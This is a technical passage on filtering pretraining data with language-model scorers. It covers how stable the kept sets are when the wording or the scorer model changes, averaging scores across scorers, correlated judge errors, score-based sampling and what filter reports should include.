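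Three runs on each kind of training data can detect only large effects. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% margin on the difference between two kinds of data is about ±4.5 points. With ten runs on each, it falls to about ±1.9. Three runs would clearly show a gap as large as the one between Tice and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models, but even ten might not show the effect of a good paraphrase.

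To cover more than one paraphrase, researchers could instead train five models, each on the documents kept under a different paraphrase, and compare the spread in their results with that of five models trained on the original kept set with different seeds. This design can detect only a large effect. With five models in each group, the standard deviation across paraphrases would have to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation across seeds for the difference to be statistically significant.

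The computing time required is probably the main reason nobody has done this. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so twelve runs would take 240,000 hours. A shorter design would train one model on unfiltered data and switch to the different kept sets only for the last 50 billion tokens, which would cut the total to roughly 40,000 hours. Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents only at this late stage gave most of the benefit. But those documents were written to be about AI behaviour, and the differences between two kept sets would be far more diluted, so the shorter design could miss an effect that builds up over a full training run.

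## Making the kept set depend less on one wording or model

If rewording the rubric or changing the scorer model replaces a third of the kept documents, a developer can score each document with several wordings or models and combine the results. Two filters built this way agree more than two filters that each use a single scoring. Averaging the scores increases agreement more than counting how many scorings accept a document. Combining scorings can't correct a mistake that all of them share.

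### All, any or average

Suppose two scorings each keep 10% of a pool and share 66% of what they keep, as in the million-document example. Keeping only the documents in both sets leaves 6.6% of the pool, while keeping every document in either set leaves 13.4% (10% + 10% − 6.6%). A developer can also average each document's two ranks and keep the 10% with the best averages.

For JQL, Ali and colleagues kept a document only if its score from each of the three students was above that student's percentile cut-off, to limit the influence of any one model's bias or noise. At their stricter setting, the top 30% of documents passed each student's cut-off. If the students' scores had a correlation of about 0.87, then under the normal model only about 20% of documents passed all three. A developer using this rule should therefore choose the cut-offs based on the share of documents that pass all of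 them.

Su and colleagues ranked each document with three classifiers and used its highest ranking, because they needed enough good text for long training runs. The combined filter classified 25% of tokens as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for each classifier alone, and the resulting model's average benchmark score was slightly higher.

If a document is kept when any scorer accepts it, a single scorer that treats discussing honesty as showing it will let in many codes of ethics. If every scorer must accept it, a single scorer that doesn't count fictional characters as people will remove nearly all the novels. Averaging the scores limits both effects.

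It also gives the most stable kept set. Suppose two developers each combine three scorings, every pair of the six has a correlation of 0.7, and both developers adjust their cut-offs to keep 10% of the pool. The normal model gives:

| How each developer decides | Overlap share between the two filters |
| --- | --- |
| One scoring only | 0.47 |
| Keep what any of the three accepts | 0.56 |
| Keep what all three accept | 0.58 |
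| Average the three | 0.65 |

Averaging scores is therefore a sensible default for choosing the best documents. When text is plentiful and a bad document would do real damage, it makes sense to keep only documents that pass every scorer. Keeping any document that passes at least one scorer makes sense when text is scarce.

When filtering out harmful text, it is often better to remove a document if any scorer rates it harmful, as Maini and colleagues did by taking the higher of two harm scores. Averaging the scores could keep a threat written in slang if only one of three scorers recognizes the slang.

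When any one scorer can flag a document, every scorer's false alarms count. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of the harm classifier that Maini and colleagues released. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored 975 documents that the classifier had rated "severe", the top level, and gave only 2.7% of them the same rating. Some of the others may still have been harmful to a lesser degree. The project tolerated the false alarms because it added written reflections to flagged documents instead of deleting them, so a false alarm did little harm, while a missed document got no reflection. A developer who deletes flagged documents loses good text with each false alarm, and should first read a sample of what each scorer would remove on its own.

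### How much averaging helps

Let X₁ to Xₘ be m scorings of the same documents, each rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of r between every pair. The variance of their average is

(m + m(m − 1)r) / m² = (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

Now take a second average of m other scorings, which have the same correlation r with each other and with the first group. The covariance between the two averages is the mean of m² covariances that all equal r, so it is also r. Dividing by the variance gives the correlation between the averages:

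r_avg = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it gets longer. With r = 0.7, it gives:

| Scorings in each average | Correlation between averages | Overlap share, top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The first few scorings help most. An overlap share of 0.9 would take about 40.

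If a filter uses a student classifier, the developer can average the labels from the different rubric wordings or scorer models and train one student on the averages. The extra scoring adds work only when labelling, because there is still just one student to run over the corpus.

Whether to average over models or wordings depends on which change the filter should withstand. In an invented example, 70% of the variance in scores is common to every model and wording, 15% comes from the model, 10% from the wording and 5% from random noise. Averaging five wordings from one model shrinks the wording and noise parts to 2% and 1%, but leaves the model's 15% unchanged. The correlation with a filter built the same way from another model and other wordings is then 70/88 = 0.80, for an overlap share of about 0.56. Using three models with a different wording each takes three scorings per document instead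 of five and gives the correlation of 0.875 in the table. If wording had a larger effect than the model, adding wordings would help more.

### Why to average ranks

Averaging raw scores gives more weight to scorers that use more of the scale. If one scorer's scores have four times the standard deviation of another's, they will largely determine the order of the averages. Converting each set of scores to ranks before averaging removes this difference.

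Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tested what happens when judges distort their scales but keep the items they score in the same order. They used ten judges that each rated a different quality of a chatbot's answers, such as truthfulness or clarity, and made the judges' scores too harsh, too generous or too close to the middle of the scale. The share of variance in simulated human preferences explained by the plain average then fell by up to 40%. That probably overstates the danger for a filter with a percentile threshold, because a uniform shift in scores doesn't change which documents it keeps. Uneven stretching of the scale does change the order of the averages, and combining ranks instead of scores protects against this.

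Sprejer and colleagues trained a model to combine the ten scores, and it explained 58% of the variance, compared with 50% for their average. Training such a model requires examples with agreed scores, which the developer of a value filter may not have.

Plain ranks compress the top of the list, where the best 1% and the best 0.1% are less than one percentile apart. A developer with a strict filter can convert the ranks to positions on a bell curve before averaging, which spreads out the top of the list and also fits the formula's assumptions better.

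### Models share their mistakes

In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine judge models carry about two votes' worth of independent information. It comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of φ = 0.391. The number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as that of k correlated ones is

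k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. More judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The sample had more ambiguous items than usual, and on those a model that disagrees with a narrow human majority isn't clearly wrong. But the estimated number of independent votes was also about two when the models chose the better of two chatbot answers.

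The formula for effective votes closely resembles the one for averages, but correlation has the opposite effect on what a developer gains. Models that make the same mistakes produce very similar kept sets but add little independent evidence about which documents are good, so a high overlap after averaging can come from shared mistakes.

The effect on accuracy can be calculated. If each scoring has a correlation of v with the ideal judgement, the average of m scorings has a correlation of

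v √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r))

which can't exceed v/√r however many scorings go into it. The JQL students had correlations of up to 0.74 with human scores and about 0.87 with each other. Averaging three such students would raise the correlation with human scores to about 0.77, and averaging any number of them would raise it to at most 0.79.

Better models aren't necessarily more independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared groups of judges on pairs of chatbot answers. Ten judges made from five small open models, each with two prompts, were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4. A mixed group of six leading models and five small ones was worth 3.8, but its majority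 vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% compared with 93.3%). On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better. Adding weaker models for independence may therefore lower accuracy, and a developer would need some trusted labels to find out.

Studies conflict on whether it is better to add models or wordings. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks e-commerce labels with a panel of judges, reports that judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Subasic and colleagues instead found that combining wordings gave more reliable results than combining models. Hossain and colleagues found that sharing a prompt style did not affect how strongly errors correlated, while sharing a model family raised the correlation on one dataset and lowered it on another. The better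 choice probably depends on the task, so a developer should measure both effects on the real rubric.

More sophisticated voting rules seem to help little. The established methods that Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues trained a system to choose the best voting rule using a small set of trusted examples, and it chose a plain majority vote for each of eight new datasets.

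Averaging can't remove a bias that every scorer shares. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 to ignore language when it compared texts, but the rating model trained on its answers still slightly favoured English. That model also rated some pages highly for educational value because they were about schools and universities, although they taught nothing. If every scorer similarly gave documents high honesty scores for being about honesty, two averaged filters would agree closely but both keep a corpus full of ethics codes, a mistake that probe documents would reveal.

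### Spending extra scorings where they matter

Scoring every document with five wordings is wasteful if most would get the same decision each time. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether a judge's first verdict would match the most common verdict across five wordings. They ran the other wordings only when the classifier predicted a mismatch. This gave the same decision as using all five wordings in 86% of cases, compared with 44% for a single wording. They estimate that it takes about twice as much compute as a single prompt, while using all five wordings takes five times as much.

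The actual number of calls per case could be higher. The classifier correctly recognised 69% of the cases that needed no further prompts, but the calculation applies this 69% to all cases. For ratings with more than two levels, only 44% of first verdicts matched the consensus. Using that share and the classifier's published error rates gives an average of about three calls per case. Subasic and colleagues also didn't compare their method with repeating one wording for the same number of calls, so some of the benefit may come from scoring each case more than once, regardless of wording.

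A simpler sign that value filters are likely to disagree about a document is a score close to the cut-off. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes a similar approach to labelling harmful prompts. Three classifiers scored every prompt, and only those with an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65 went to human annotators.

In the million-document example, under the normal model, about 70% of the disagreements are among documents that the first scoring ranks between the top 5% and the top 20%. Rescoring that 15% of the pool would therefore cover most of the documents whose place in the corpus is uncertain. The other 30% of disagreements are further from the cut-off and include the most serious ones, such as a novel that gets a 0 because its characters aren't real. Checking a random sample from outside the band would show whether the first scorer makes such mistakes.

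Rescoring only part of the pool makes most sense when the scorer model takes a lot of compute to run. JQL's student models share an embedding model that accounts for nearly all of their compute, so running three takes little more than running one, and a developer might as well average their scores for every document.

### Sampling instead of cutting

A sharp cut-off makes small differences in score matter too much. Wettig and colleagues instead sampled documents with a probability that rises with the score. At each draw, the chance of picking document i is proportional to

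exp(sᵢ / τ)

where sᵢ is the document's score, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and τ is a "temperature". As τ approaches zero, this becomes a sharp cut that keeps only the top documents. As τ grows, it approaches random sampling. At τ = 2, a document that scores one standard deviation higher than another is about 1.65 times as likely to be picked at each draw.

They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen from 260 billion:

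| How documents were chosen, by educational value | Average score on ten benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring only | 40.2 |
| At random, ignoring the scores | 45.0 |
| Sampled with τ = 2 | 46.7 |

The sharp cut, which kept only the top-scoring documents, did worse than ignoring the scores, probably because those documents covered too little of the range of ordinary text. It also exaggerated the filter's bias toward some topics, occupations and regions. The FineWeb-Edu corpus later did well with a fixed threshold, so sharp cuts can work.

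If a developer samples 10% of a pool twice at τ = 2 with identical scores, the two samples will share only about an eighth of their documents, because the draws are random. Giving each document a fixed random number and reusing it for both scorings avoids this. When two scorings have a correlation of 0.88, their samples then share about 90% of their documents, compared with 66% for a sharp cut.

Much of that stability comes from weaker filtering. The sampled documents score on average about half a standard deviation above the pool, compared with 1.75 standard deviations for the top 10%. At a high enough temperature, two filters using the same random numbers would agree perfectly because the scores would no longer affect which documents they kept. An overlap figure for a sampling filter therefore means little unless the developer also reports how much the filter raises the average score.

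A related option is to repeat good documents more often. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, compares this with a flat quality filter in small models trained on 100 billion tokens and finds that repetition does consistently better. With repetition, a small drop in score might give a document two copies instead of three, whereas a sharp cutoff would remove it altogether.

Neither method suits the removal of seriously harmful text, since a low chance of selection still lets some of it through.

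### What a developer should report

Maini and colleagues publish a "data safety report card" with their datasets, which gives the safety scores and how often different kinds of harmful text occur. A value filter's report should also let readers judge how much the corpus depends on the rubric's wording and the scorer model. It should include:

- the full rubric and every paraphrase tested, with the method for checking that they are equivalent
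- the scorer model's exact version and settings, and how much of each document it reads
- the student classifier's design, including its embedding model and the number of labels
- the cut-off, the rule for ties, and the keep rate in both documents and tokens
- the rule for combining scorings, and what happens to documents that get no score
- the repeat baseline and the overlap share (of the removed sets, for a removal filter) for each new wording and scorer model, measured at the real cut-off, with intervals
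- the types of document that only one version of the filter keeps, with examples

Releasing the scores for a sample of documents would let others test different cut-offs and ways of combining scorings.

### Choosing an acceptable overlap

No single threshold for acceptable overlap suits every filter. An overlap of 70% after a change of wording or model would be poor if two runs of the unchanged filter shared 95% of their documents, but about as good as possible if they shared 72%. The natural starting point for setting a threshold is therefore the overlap between repeat runs of the whole unchanged pipeline.

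One reasonable rule is that rewording the rubric should replace no more documents than noise does. Suppose the repeat baseline is 0.78, so noise replaces 22% of the kept documents. If rewording alone would also replace 22%, the two together replace about √(0.22² + 0.22²) = 31%, because their squares roughly add. The overlap between wordings should then be at least 0.69.

This rule is too lenient for noisy scorers and impossible to meet for a scorer that gives identical scores on every run, so the developer also needs a limit based on what the corpus is for. Much more swapping among the better documents is acceptable if the filter is mainly meant to remove junk than if it is meant to select for honesty.

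For a removal filter, the limit should depend on the harm that gets through. Suppose two versions of the filter each remove 5% of a billion documents, with an overlap share of 0.64 between the removed sets. Each version then removes 18 million documents that the other keeps. If the developer reads 300 of these at random and finds nothing harmful, as many as 1% of the 18 million, or 180,000 documents, could still be harmful. That might be acceptable for crude insults but not for instructions for making weapons. The developer should set the limit before running the test.
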